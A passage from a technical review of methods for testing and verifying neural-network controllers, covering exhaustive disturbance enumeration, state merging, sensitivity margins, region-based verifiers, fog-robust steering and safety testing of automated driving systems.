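When two runs reach the same state, the tester can skip the rest of the second run if the first had at least as many steps left. The whole state must match, including the network's memory, the monitor and the disturbance generator. The generator matters because a run that has used up its permitted faults has fewer possible continuations than one that has not. If the horizon is 100 and a depth-first search first reaches a state at step 90, it explores only ten steps from there. If it reaches the same state again at step 20, 80 steps remain and it still has to check the last 70. A breadth-first search, which completes each step for all runs before moving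 to the next, avoids this problem because its first visit to a state is always the earliest.

Suppose a plant has 40,960 states, as Crazy Climber does, and any of four disturbances may occur at each step. There are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 100 disturbances, but simulating each disturbance once from each state covers them all in 163,840 steps.

Merging nearly equal states can hide a failure. Testers may want to merge them because a plant with real-valued positions and speeds rarely returns to exactly the same state. Suppose that the network pushes left when the pole leans 2.0000 degrees and right when it leans 2.0001. Two almost identical runs then separate at the next push. If the first passes and the tester skips the second, a failure in the second goes unnoticed and the campaign may return a false PASS. Conventional controllers can switch abruptly too, but their thresholds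 are usually written in the code. A network's thresholds are not, so it is hard to choose a safe tolerance for merging states in advance.

Such merging can still help find failures, as in the tool of Lerda and colleagues, because every run that is simulated is real.

Tappler and colleagues suggest a less exact shortcut, which is to leave the elapsed time out of the state so that the search can detect when it returns to a place. This is sensible for finding a route, but if the monitor checks a deadline, visits to the same place at different times are different states.

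STARLA goes further and groups states by the network's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward for each action. Two states s₁ and s₂ count as equal if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉

where d sets how coarse the grouping is and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The tool then joins the first part of one run to the second part of another at such a pair of states. But similar estimates do not mean similar positions and speeds, so some of the joined runs could never happen.

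Zolfagharian and colleagues therefore execute the final candidates. If the network chooses an action that differs from the planned one, they give it the planned state as input instead of the real one. They justify this by noting that in 94% of such cases on Cart Pole, the two states had a cosine distance below 0.25. This is weak support because cosine distance ignores magnitude. If every value in one state is four times the corresponding value in the other, the distance is zero. A failure found this way is a counterexample only if the disturbance model includes sensor errors as large as the difference between the planned and real states.

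Continuous states can be merged safely. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) follows whole sets of states and merges a set into an earlier one only if the earlier set contains it entirely. This cannot hide a failure, but it can make the result too pessimistic. In a task where a paddle keeps a ball bouncing for 20 steps, using rectangular sets, merging reduced the computing time from 91 to 30 minutes but raised the upper bound on the probability of failure from 0.006 to 0.63. With octagons, the bound was 0 with or without merging, and merging reduced the time from 111 to 33 minutes.

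Kapinski, Donzé and colleagues group nearby states when testing conventional controllers. They use bisimulation functions, which bound how far apart two neighbouring runs can drift. If a simulated run stays further than that bound from every unsafe state, its neighbours are safe too.

### Bad runs behind good averages

Developers usually judge a learned controller by its average score. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, show how much this average can hide. One of their tasks is to swing a pendulum up and hold it upright. The controller receives a penalty at each step, mainly the square of the pendulum's angle from upright, so the best possible score is 0. They compared a deep network with short formulas for the same task. In the simulator used for training, the network averaged −149 per 200-step run,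 and a formula from earlier work averaged −150.

The team then searched for starting states that lead to very bad runs of 1,000 steps. For one type of formula, whose versions averaged −207 and −165 in the ordinary test, they found a run with a total of −9,869.6. This is the penalty for hanging straight down without moving for the whole run, 1,000 times π². Both versions of the formula apply zero force in that position, so the pendulum probably hung there throughout.

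The formula that had averaged −150 could also leave the pendulum swinging forever without settling when the simulator used time steps of 0.01 seconds or less instead of 0.05. Cyranka and colleagues proved this with interval arithmetic, which accounts for every rounding error, so rounding errors don't explain the endless swinging.

Deep networks did better, but not perfectly. On the pendulum, the search found no stable endless swinging for the deep network. Its worst run scored −426 with the time step used in training and −819 with half that step. In another task, a cart has to swing a pole up and balance it. With half the training time step, the network averaged 761 with a standard deviation of only 18, yet the search found a run of 2,000 steps with a total of −396,075. The pole's angle can account for at most 2,000 points of that. The rest is a penalty for speed that the team had added for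 the search, so the system must have been moving wildly. (The search also ignored the limits of the track, which would normally have ended the run.)

Averages miss such cases. Suppose the pendulum hangs motionless from 1% of starting states, scoring −1,974 over 200 steps. The average would fall only from −149 to about −167, a small change when individual runs have a standard deviation of 86. And 100 random runs would have a 37% chance of including none of these starts.

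A network with a higher average reward can be less safe. Among the Mario networks that Tappler and colleagues trained for only 20,000 episodes, the safest one earned the lowest reward. Across all their networks, however, higher reward usually went with fewer failures (correlation −0.7).

Bounded exhaustive testing gives a FAIL for a single violation rather than averaging over runs. It can detect a pendulum left hanging only if the monitor checks a suitable requirement, such as "upright within ten seconds", and the campaign includes a starting state from which the controller fails. A campaign with one fixed starting state could miss every run that Cyranka and colleagues found. The tester can treat the choice of starting state as an extra disturbance at the start of the run, but this multiplies the number of sequences by the number of starting states.

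### No full campaign so far

As of December 2026, no published campaign appears to run every permitted disturbance sequence on a neural controller and use checkpoints to avoid re-simulating the openings that sequences share. The methods above each use part of this approach, but none combines a disturbance model, complete enumeration and saved simulator states.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) finds that the most mature tools check a single decision, for example whether any small sensor error could make a network steer towards an obstacle. Only three entries in its table of tools deal with several steps. Scale is the main difficulty in checking several steps, and the field has no standard benchmarks for comparing such tools.

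In the survey, the category "enumeration-based" verification means finding all the input regions where a network chooses an unsafe action. Doing this exactly is slow, even for a single decision. On one aircraft task it took 6,352 seconds, while two approximate methods found about 90% of the unsafe region in less than a second.

Marzari and colleagues name recurrent policies as an open problem. A verification tool has to work out which hidden states the network could be in at a given moment, and the usual approximations include states that no real history could produce, so the tool may report failures that cannot happen. Bounded exhaustive testing would avoid this because every hidden state in a campaign comes from an actual run, as long as the checkpoints restore it correctly. It would cover only the histories that the disturbance model permits, but it would need no approximation for them.

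Nobody seems to have tried this, although a campaign for the cart would take about as many simulation steps as Zolfagharian and colleagues used, so the amount of computation alone doesn't explain the gap. Part of the reason may be that the usual training environments generate their random events internally. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, a test case consists of a simulator state and a key that fixes all later randomness. This makes each test repeatable, but a tester can't tell from the key which events it will produce, and two keys may produce the same events. Trying many keys is therefore still sampling. To enumerate the events, a tester would first have to define them in a disturbance model instead of leaving them to the simulator's random-number generator.

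## Values and moments between the tested ones

In the running example, the cart weighs 0.455, 1.455 or 2.455 kg, and its weight changes only at the start of a time quantum. A real cart could weigh 1.9 kg, or gain weight a third of the way through a quantum. The 59,049 runs include neither case, so a PASS does not directly cover them.

Faults leave a smaller gap, because a sensor that can only work or fail has no values in between. But a fault can still start at an untested moment or last for an untested time. In the 2013 fuel-control experiment, every fault lasted exactly one second, and the requirement let the fuel variable stay at 0 for just as long. Suppose that a controller held this variable at 0 for exactly as long as a sensor was faulty. It would pass every run, and a real fault of 1.1 seconds would violate the requirement. (Nothing suggests that the tested controller behaved this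 way.)

### The engineering argument

In 2021, Mancini and colleagues considered a finite selection of input values sufficient, because man-made systems have to meet their requirements with some robustness to changes in their inputs. They call this an engineering view rather than a purely mathematical one. A tester can divide a continuous range into steps. For constantly varying noise, the tester has to describe the noise with a few numbers, such as the first coefficients of its Fourier series, and then enumerate rounded values of those numbers. In 2023, Mancini and colleagues added that the time quantum can be arbitrarily small.

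But robustness is a requirement, and one purpose of the test is to determine whether a particular controller meets it. Refining the grid relies less on assuming robustness, but it takes more runs. Halving the cart's time quantum squares the number of sequences, from 59,049 to about 3.5 billion. Halving the spacing between weights instead gives five weights and 9,765,625 sequences.

Refining the grid takes much less computation when the number of faults is limited. With a quantum of half a second, the 2013 fuel-control rules would permit 32,522,473 sequences if each fault still lasted one second. That is about eight times the original number, so the campaign would take roughly four weeks instead of three and a half days. The tester would still need to know how much can change between the points of the refined grid.

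### How quickly nearby runs separate

Let F(s, u) be the state one time step after disturbance u strikes state s. F includes both the controller and the plant, and s includes the network's memory if it has one. Suppose that there are two numbers L and M such that, for all states s and s′ and all disturbances u and u′,

|F(s, u) − F(s′, u′)| ≤ L·|s − s′| + M·|u − u′|

where the bars stand for distance. One step then magnifies a difference between states by at most L and a difference between disturbances by at most M.

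Now compare a real run with a tested run that starts in the same state and whose disturbances differ from the real ones by at most d at every step. If eᵢ is the distance between the two runs after i steps, then e₀ = 0 and

eᵢ₊₁ ≤ L·eᵢ + M·d

The distance is therefore at most M·d after one step, M·d·(1 + L) after two and M·d·(1 + L + L²) after three. After h steps it is at most

M·d·(1 + L + … + Lʰ⁻¹) = M·d·(Lʰ − 1)/(L − 1)

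If L is exactly 1, the sum is simply M·d·h. The table shows the factor that multiplies M·d.

| L | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | about 138,000 |

When L is 0.9, earlier differences shrink as new ones appear, and the factor never exceeds 10, however long the run. When L is 1.1, the difference from the first step alone can grow more than 12,000-fold by the end of 100 steps.

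A change at an untested moment can be treated similarly. If the tester moves it to the nearest moment on the grid, the real and tested runs receive different inputs for at most half a quantum, τ/2. If different inputs can drive the states apart at a speed of at most v, each moved change adds a difference of at most about v·τ/2. Each later step can multiply this difference by up to L.

A smaller quantum reduces the differences that arise from timing, but not how much they grow afterwards. If a full step multiplies differences by L, each half step multiplies them by about √L, so two half steps still multiply them by about L.

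### The margin that makes a proof

If every tested run stays further from a violation than the bound, then no run within d of a tested one can violate the requirement. The finite set of runs then proves safety, in the simulated plant, for infinitely many disturbance sequences. This requires the monitor to report how close each run came to a violation, not just whether one occurred. The bound also has to hold during each step and at its end.

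For the cart, any weight from 0.455 to 2.455 kg is within 0.5 kg of a tested one, so d is 0.5 kg. Suppose a 0.5 kg difference can shift the pole by at most 0.05 degrees in one step, and the tester measures all differences between states on the same scale. Over ten steps, the required margin is 0.33 degrees if L is 0.9 and 0.80 degrees if L is 1.1. If the pole stays within 11 degrees in every tested run, it also stays within the 12-degree limit at the untested weights in both cases.

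Over 100 steps, the margin for L = 0.9 is still 0.5 degrees, but for L = 1.1 it is about 6,900 degrees, too large to be useful. Reducing the second margin to 0.5 degrees would require a grid of about 27,600 weights, spaced 73 milligrams apart.

The disturbance model must also permit a tested sequence near every real one. Suppose a rule limits each change in weight to 1.2 kg. A real cart may then go from 0.9 to 2.0 kg. The only tested weight within 0.5 kg of 0.9 kg is 0.455 kg, and the only one within 0.5 kg of 2.0 kg is 2.455 kg. A change between these two is 2 kg, which breaks the rule, so the campaign contains no run close enough to the real one.

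The hardest part is finding L. Simulation can't give an upper limit on L, because the largest magnification seen in any number of runs is only a lower limit, but it can give useful estimates. In *NExG*, Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022) train a network on pairs of nearby runs to predict which change in the starting state would move a later state in a chosen direction. They use these predictions to steer simulations towards unsafe states, and test the method on 20 plants with neural controllers and up to six state variables. They also point out that proven limits on this kind of sensitivity can turn simulations into guarantees for whole regions, but that the number of runs may grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

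Some policies have no finite L. A network that switches abruptly from pushing left to pushing right can push opposite ways in two nearly identical states. As those states get closer to the switching angle, the difference between them shrinks but the difference one step later does not, so the ratio of the later difference to the earlier one grows without bound. This affects every policy that chooses between a few fixed actions. Networks with continuous outputs usually have a finite L, but it may be very large.

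### Measurements on trained policies

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how small differences in state grow under policies trained with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven simulated tasks. They shifted the state by 0.0001 and followed the difference for 1,000 steps, rescaling it regularly to keep it small. From this they calculated the Lyapunov exponent λ, which means that a small difference grows on average by a factor of about e^λ per step.

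A positive exponent rules out an L below 1. A negative exponent supports an L below 1 less conclusively, because the exponent is an average over sampled runs, while L has to hold everywhere.

On a cart with a pole, SAC and TD3 policies had negative exponents, so small differences died away, while Dreamer V3 policies had slightly positive exponents. On tasks with a walking figure or a running cheetah, all three algorithms' policies had positive exponents. When no controller acted, the exponents were zero, so the trained policies caused the divergence. In one example, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to a clearly different run after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied considerably.

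The engineering argument is therefore plausible for some learned controllers and wrong for others, even on the same plant. But runs that diverge don't necessarily fail. Under Dreamer V3, the cart and pole kept moving within a region that earned high rewards, and the rewards were stable. A requirement that the pole stay within 12 degrees could hold throughout such a region. The growth bound would not show this, because it allows differences to grow forever.

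Training can reduce the divergence. *GIFT* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that cuts the exponents of SAC and PPO policies (PPO is another common training algorithm) to about a tenth. If ln L fell by the same proportion, an L of 1.1 would become about 1.01, and the factor for 100 steps would drop from about 138,000 to 166.

Other methods build stability into training. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the ideal policy brings the plant towards its target exponentially fast, so bounded disturbances have bounded effects. The paper extends this result to learned policies close enough to the ideal one. The guarantee limits the plant's distance from its target rather than the distance between two runs, but a tester could use it in much the same way to set a margin.

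### Following whole regions

A tester can avoid the worst-case L by calculating where a whole region of states can go. This requires a neural network verifier, which bounds the network's output over a range of inputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how one leading verifier does this. It bounds each nonlinear operation from below and above with linear functions, then combines these bounds through the whole network. If the resulting bounds are too loose to give an answer, it splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

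Such limits are safe but often too wide. If a car travelling at 10 to 12 m/s loses half its speed, its new speed is 5 to 6 m/s. A program that first calculates the loss as 5 to 6 m/s and then subtracts it gets 4 to 7 m/s, because it combines the lowest speed with the largest loss and the highest speed with the smallest loss. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, call this one-step error. They reduce it by analysing the controller and the plant together as one large network.

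Their main example is an emergency braking system that must stop a car before it hits a stationary car. The controller sees only a camera image and the car's speed. No formula describes every image a camera could produce, so a second network generates the images from the distance to the obstacle and four extra inputs that represent everything else that affects them. The proofs therefore cover generated images, not real ones.

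Cai and colleagues divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. They first ran 5,000 simulations from random points in each cell. These showed that 3,463 cells were unsafe, so no proof could have succeeded for them. They then ran the verifier on the remaining 6,537.

With a one-step lookahead, the verifier could not prove any cell safe, not even the one with the slowest cars furthest from the obstacle. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one 0.05-second step, while a cell is 60 centimetres long. A few cars cross into the next cell, and the analysis then treats that whole cell as reachable. At the next step, cars at its far edge cross into the cell after that. This repeats until the analysis wrongly marks the obstacle as reachable.

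To reduce this multi-step error, the team joined several steps into one larger network, so that the analysis rounded to whole cells less often. Joining two steps was enough to prove 384 cells safe. Joining three proved 2,669 safe and left 3,868 undecided, and joining more took too much computing time. The table shows the three-step results for this controller at different control rates.

| Control decisions per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe | Undecided |
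|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 6,035 | 348 |

Slower control makes the car slightly less safe, but it makes the proof much easier because the car moves further in each step and the analysis rounds less often. These proofs don't apply to the car that makes 20 decisions per second.

An undecided cell may be safe. If 5,000 random runs from that cell end without a crash, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.06% of such runs would crash. But the tester still can't rule out a crash, as the proof was meant to do.

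Region analysis can also produce results with no time limit, which a campaign of bounded runs can't do. In another example, Cai and colleagues analyzed an aircraft that a network steered along a taxiway. After 26 seconds, the calculated set of possible states stopped changing. No state outside that set was reachable from then on, so the result held for a run of any length.

### What CLIPPER settled

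*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) applied a new program, CLIPPER, to the 3,868 undecided cells. CLIPPER represents several steps of the whole control loop, including the plant's equations, as one graph and tracks how quantities at different steps depend on one another. When its limits are too loose, it can split the range of a state at any step or split the problem into cases where a particular neuron is on or off.

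The researchers used three methods on the undecided cells:

- The first doesn't analyse the network at all. The controller can never command less than zero braking, and drag alone slows the car, so a cell is safe if the car would stop in time without braking. This settled 1,105 cells.
- The second follows a box of possible states one step at a time until the car stops. It settled 44 cells.
- The third calculates limits across several steps in a single pass, without rounding to a box in between. It settled 9 cells.

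Some cells appear in more than one of these counts. Together the methods settled 1,116 cells, or 29%, and left 2,752 undecided.

All but 11 of the settled cells needed only the argument about drag. That argument would hold for any controller, including one that never brakes, so we learn nothing about this network from it. A simple physical calculation can add a lot to a verifier, but the rest of the problem remains hard.

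CLIPPER did much better on controllers that receive a few numbers instead of images. It was run on 12 standard problems from a 2025 competition, with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 steps. The requirement holds in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved this for six. It never split a neuron, because most of the looseness came from the plant's equations rather than from the small networks.

### Every strength of fog

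*Testing Between the Test Cases* asks a narrower question, about steering in poor visibility. The team trained four small networks to steer a car from camera images in the simulator CARLA. There were two for a highway and two for a main road with tighter bends, and one of each pair had seen only clear conditions in training. At points along each route, the team rendered the same view in clear conditions and in fog, at night or with a low sun. They then considered every blend of the two images:

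blend = clear + s·(degraded − clear), with s anywhere from 0 to 1

Because the family of images depends on one number, s, the verifier can handle the images efficiently. It divided the range of s into 16 parts and calculated how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image. On the main road, it did this at 133 points and averaged the deviations over the route.

The team calculated the permitted deviation from a simple model of a car. A constant steering error ε, in radians, held for T seconds at speed v moves a car with wheelbase w sideways by about

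v²T²ε/(2w)

The car has 0.67 metres of room on each side of its lane. At a constant 20 mph and with T = 1.85 seconds, it can tolerate an average error of about 0.84 degrees. The team derived T by comparing steering errors with actual lane departures in the highway runs, and reused it unchanged on the main road.

The proof is exact for the steering output at the recorded points, but its link to lane-keeping is much weaker. If the car drifts, its camera records images from positions the analysis did not include. Averaging also lets errors cancel, so a network that steers two degrees too far left for half the route and two degrees too far right for the other half would meet the criterion while leaving its lane. The team tried judging each network by its worst single image instead, but that criterion rejected networks that drove well. A half-and-half blend also may not look like fog of half the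 density.

Even so, the results matched closed-loop driving fairly well, and no approved network left its lane. Each road had six cases, excluding clear conditions, where the deviation is zero by definition. All six highway verdicts agreed with the driving, but T had been fitted on that road. On the main road, four of six agreed. In the other two, the network trained on all conditions drove well in fog and at night, but the verifier did not approve it.

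The team found specific patterns of fog and darkness, varying from point to point along the road, for which the network's average error exceeded the tolerance, so the two disagreements are not due to loose limits. The laps in CARLA used one strength throughout, so they could not include such patterns.

The main-road network trained only in clear conditions had its largest errors at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. Its average error was 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog but 1.01 times at a fog strength of 0.41. For low sun, the error was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength but 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60. A tester who applied the criterion only to fully degraded images would have approved this network in both conditions.

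The study's driving results do not support its conclusion that these failures lay between the test cases. The laps used full fog and full low sun, and the network left its lane on every one. The criterion had therefore underestimated the danger at full strength, and its higher values at intermediate strengths happened to correct the verdict. The team would have to drive laps at intermediate strengths to find out whether they are actually worse, and it leaves that to future work.

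### What each approach needs

| Approach | What the tester needs | What a positive result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on a grid | A simulator | The tested values and moments |
| Runs on a grid with a margin | A simulator and proven limits L and M | Everything within d of a tested sequence |
| Region analysis of the whole loop | Plant equations and network weights, plus an image generator for camera-based controllers | Every state and disturbance in the region |
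| Blended images | Network weights and paired images from a renderer | Steering output for every blend at the recorded points |

Li and colleagues' verifier requires the controller and the plant to be written as a single chain of mathematical operations that it supports. This takes the network's weights, which an outside tester may not have. Simulators such as CARLA are too complex to express in this form, and Cai and colleagues were left with thousands of undecided cells even for a plant with two state variables. For a large simulated plant, a grid of runs may be the only practical choice.

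A tester in that position can still check some of the gaps. If the monitor records how close each run came to a violation, the tester can repeat the runs with the smallest margins, using values and moments halfway between those on the grid. For the cart, the tester could repeat each of the 100 closest runs with the weight raised or lowered by half a kilogram at one of the ten steps. Trying every such change takes at most 2,000 extra runs. Any failure among them is a real counterexample if such weights can occur. If none fail, the tester has more evidence, but not proof, that the controller doesn't fail between the tested values.

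## Automated driving systems

For an automated car, most disturbances come from other road users. A tester can model these disturbances by giving each surrounding car a short list of manoeuvres and a fixed interval at which it may switch between them. The plant then consists of the tested car, the road and the traffic. There is no complete campaign on a learned driving policy to report, so the evidence comes from related work: an exhaustive check of a conventional planner, small sets of deliberately hard cases, and searches for collisions that don't cover every sequence.

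### Counting manoeuvres

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) lets another car choose among five manoeuvres at every step: move to the left lane, move to the right lane, speed up, slow down or carry on as before. Carrying on is the "no disturbance" option.

Suppose two cars choose in this way once a second for eight seconds. Each step has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, so there are 25⁸, or about 1.5 × 10¹¹, sequences. If each run takes ten seconds of computing time, running them all on one simulator would take about 48,000 years. Checkpoints would cut the number of simulation steps by a factor of 7.7, which still leaves more than 6,000 years.

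Drivers rarely change manoeuvre every second, so the tester might limit each car to one change. Each car then has 5 sequences with no change and 7 × 5 × 4 = 140 with one, because there are seven moments for the change, five possible manoeuvres before it and four after it. Two cars have 145² = 21,025 combinations of sequences, which take 2.4 days to run. Checkpoints reduce the campaign from 168,200 steps to 61,800, or about 21 hours if saving and loading take no time.

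| Changes allowed per car | Sequences per car | Sequences for two cars | Time without checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 | 4 minutes |
| At most 1 | 145 | 21,025 | 2.4 days |
| At most 2 | 1,825 | 3,330,625 | 385 days |
| No limit | 390,625 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 48,000 years |

The limit of one change excludes some ordinary behaviour. For example, a driver who starts to change lanes, notices the tested car and pulls back has changed manoeuvre twice. Adding a third car with one change would require 145³, or 3,048,625, runs, about as many as allowing the first two cars a second change. Testing ten starting arrangements of the cars instead of one would increase the running time from 2.4 days to 24.

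Some sequences are redundant because they include instructions that have no effect, such as one for a car in the leftmost lane to move left. If a car's lane depends only on its own manoeuvres, the disturbance generator can track the lane and block these instructions.

### A planner checked as a model

*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, published in 2024 by König, Heinzemann and colleagues, describes how engineers at Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, checked the behaviour planner of a motorway driving system during its development. The planner is conventional C++ software that decides when to accelerate, brake or change lanes. A program translates its code into a logical model and connects it to a model of the road and traffic. A model checker then searches exhaustively for any traffic behaviour that ends in a collision, without running sequences one by one. The translation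 is automatic, so the engineers can repeat the check whenever the code changes.

The road has three straight lanes, and each model step lasts one second. At each step, every car except the tested one takes one of 15 accelerations, from −8 to 6 m/s², and may also start or abandon a lane change. For two cars, the accelerations alone allow 15¹², or about 1.3 × 10¹⁴, sequences in six seconds. These are too many to simulate individually, so the model checker represents them as logical formulas and analyzes them together. The tested car must never hit a car in front of it.

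The check exposed two faults. The first arose because the planner tracked only the nearest car ahead in each lane. In the counterexample, that car is pulling out of the lane and speeding away while another car, further ahead, brakes hard. The planner responds only to the nearest car, so it accelerates and hits the braking car. Tracking two cars ahead would not remove the underlying problem, because there could be a third.

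The second fault concerned lane changes. The planner checked only the neighbouring lane, found it free and waited two seconds before moving. During the wait, a car from the lane beyond moved into the same space. König and colleagues think ordinary testing would also have found both faults, but with considerably more effort. Neither fault seems to need more than one change of manoeuvre per car, so testing the list of 21,025 sequences might also have exposed them, given suitable starting positions.

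The table shows average times for checking the real planner.

| Other cars | Search up to a fixed number of steps | Search without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 2 | about 1 minute | 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | about 2 minutes | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | about 2 minutes | 5.7 days |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | no result |

These are the times taken to find a fault, because the real planner violated the requirement in every run counted. Both searches can find counterexamples, but only the unlimited search can prove that none exist, and the team reports such a proof only for a repaired mock planner of about 100 lines. The averages also leave out runs that never finished. With three or four cars, the team stopped some unlimited searches after weeks.

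The extracted model leaves out most of the driving system, including the perception software and the trajectory planner. It contains the logic for changing to the faster lane, which is more than 1,000 lines of code. It assumes that the car knows exactly where everything is and carries out the planner's commands exactly. The team could rule out false alarms by replaying each counterexample with the full software, and both faults were real. There is no equally simple way to check that a proof holds for the real car, and it may not hold if the model omits something dangerous.

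König and colleagues also consider neural planners, which their tools could in principle process if the network were written in C++. They judge this infeasible at present because of running time and numerical problems. Simulation avoids these problems, but only if the list of sequences is short enough to run.

### Critical configurations

Another way to shorten the list is to work out which cases are hardest. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) does this for situations where the tested car must give way, such as joining a main road. Two other cars matter. One is approaching on the main road and has priority, and the other is ahead, just past the point where the routes meet. The tested car can either stop before that conflict point or cross it before the approaching car gets there.

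Whether it can safely go first depends on how well it accelerates and brakes. The 2025 follow-up, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, states two conditions:

T ≤ xₐ / v_max

B(v) ≤ x_f

Here T is the time the tested car needs to reach the conflict point at full acceleration, and v is its speed when it gets there. The arriving car is at distance xₐ and drives at the speed limit v_max. B(v) is the distance the tested car needs to stop from speed v, and x_f is the distance from the conflict point to the stationary front car.

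For example, suppose the tested car is 12 metres from the conflict point, moving at 4 m/s, and can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 4 m/s². It reaches the point after 2 seconds at 8 m/s and then needs 8 metres to stop. If the speed limit is 15 m/s, going first is safe only when the arriving car is at least 30 metres away and the front car is at least 8 metres past the point. This pair of distances is the critical configuration. If either distance is shorter, the tested car must stop, which it can do in 2 metres.

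The useful distances also have an upper limit. Without accelerating, the tested car would arrive after 3 seconds, by which time the arriving car would have covered 45 metres. If the arriving car starts further away than that, even a controller that ignored it would pass, so the informative cases have it starting between 30 and 45 metres away. An exhaustive campaign may likewise contain thousands of sequences that no controller would fail. A tester can count them by running the list once with a car that holds its speed and lane throughout.

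The method reduces the number of cases by fixing what the other cars do. The tested car has fewer safe ways to go first if the arriving car is always closer and faster, or if the front car is always closer and slower. In the worst case, the arriving car therefore drives constantly at the speed limit and the front car stands still. The tester only has to vary the distances around the critical values, rather than enumerate manoeuvres.

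This reasoning covers stopping or going first, but not waiting to pull out just behind the arriving car. If the arriving car is slower than expected, it may still be in the way. A campaign that enumerates the arriving car's manoeuvres would include such cases.

The 2024 tests covered four autopilots: Apollo, Autoware and the ones supplied with the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. All four are modular systems, with separate programs for tasks such as planning and control. Every test case had a safe solution, so failures were not due to impossible situations. The tests revealed accidents, software failures and breaches of traffic rules. Most of the accidents happened when an autopilot switched from approaching carefully to crossing and overestimated what its car could do. Some autopilots were also so cautious that they would hold up traffic.

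### Rationality and determinacy

Testing a small set of hard cases can replace testing a large set only if the autopilot behaves consistently. Li and colleagues (2025) define two kinds of consistency. An autopilot is rational if passing a harder case implies passing every easier one. It is determinate if passing a test that starts from one state implies passing tests that start from each later state of the same manoeuvre.

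The tests covered the four modular autopilots and four end-to-end ones (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive), in which trained networks do most of the driving. The table shows how often an autopilot had an accident or broke a safety rule in a case easier than one it had passed.

| Autopilot | Type | Failures in easier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | 3.9% of lane-change tests |
| Autoware, CARLA, LGSVL | Modular | None found |
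| InterFuser | End-to-end | 1.7% of merging tests, 3.8% of lane-change tests |
| MILE | End-to-end | 7.3% of traffic-light tests |
| Transfuser | End-to-end | 4.2% of merging tests |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | 4.9% of merging tests |

All four learned systems were irrational in this sense, as was one of the four modular systems. Apollo was also needlessly cautious in 12.7% of merging tests. But the modular systems were not safer overall. At intersections with yield signs, each failed 47.5% to 61.2% of the tests at the switch from waiting to crossing, where the calculation leaves the least margin. Most of these failures are in hard cases, which a small set of critical tests would catch.

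A tester who runs only the hard cases misses irrational failures, in which an autopilot passes a hard case but fails one that is no harder. Suppose the 400 cases in a 20 by 20 grid of distances are all at least as easy as the critical one. A rational autopilot that passed at the critical distances would pass all 400. If 3.9% of them fail, as in Apollo's lane changes, the tester misses about 16 failures.

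Cars that should be irrelevant can change the outcome. LMDrive merged successfully in front of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the team added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass. König and colleagues found nothing new about their conventional planner by adding more than two cars, but LMDrive's behaviour suggests that testers of learned policies can't assume two cars are enough.

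None of the eight autopilots was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL's was when braking. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it began braking at that speed than when it had already slowed to it from 30 m/s. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres. In another test, the CARLA autopilot started at 5.0 m/s, reached 6.3 m/s as it accelerated across an intersection, and passed safely. When the team started a new test from the point where it had reached 6.3 m/s, with the same speed and the other cars in the same places, the autopilot accelerated less and collided.

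A program can be deterministic, producing the same run every time from the same start, yet lack determinacy, behaving differently when restarted halfway. This is probably because the restarted test reproduces the positions and speeds but not the autopilot's internal values, such as its planned path or how hard it was pressing the pedal.

Full enumeration doesn't rely on rationality for the cases on its list, because it runs the easy ones too. It still relies on the autopilot behaving with some consistency at distances and timings between the listed ones. A tester who limits each car to one change of manoeuvre also cannot infer that the autopilot would pass with two, even if the second change seems to make the situation easier.

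Checkpoints must be complete because positions and speeds alone do not determine how the CARLA run continues, and resuming from them would produce a false FAIL. Even with complete checkpoints, a PASS covers only manoeuvres that begin from a listed starting state. If a driver might switch the system on at 6.3 m/s in the middle of an intersection, that starting state needs its own runs.

### Guided search

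Guided search uses the results of earlier runs to decide what the traffic should do next. If the simulator can restore saved states, the search can return to a promising moment and try different traffic behavior from there, as an exhaustive campaign does. But guided search concentrates on the branches most likely to lead to a collision and may never visit the others.

Bak, Betz and colleagues (2021), in *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT*, grow a random tree of race situations. The opponent drives 20% slower or 20% faster than it intended, and the choice can change every second. The search describes each saved state by two numbers: how far round the track the tested car is, and how far ahead the opponent is. It then repeats three steps:

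1. Pick a random point in the range of these two numbers where the cars are close together.
2. Load the saved state nearest to that point.
3. Simulate one second with each of the two opponent speeds, and save both results.

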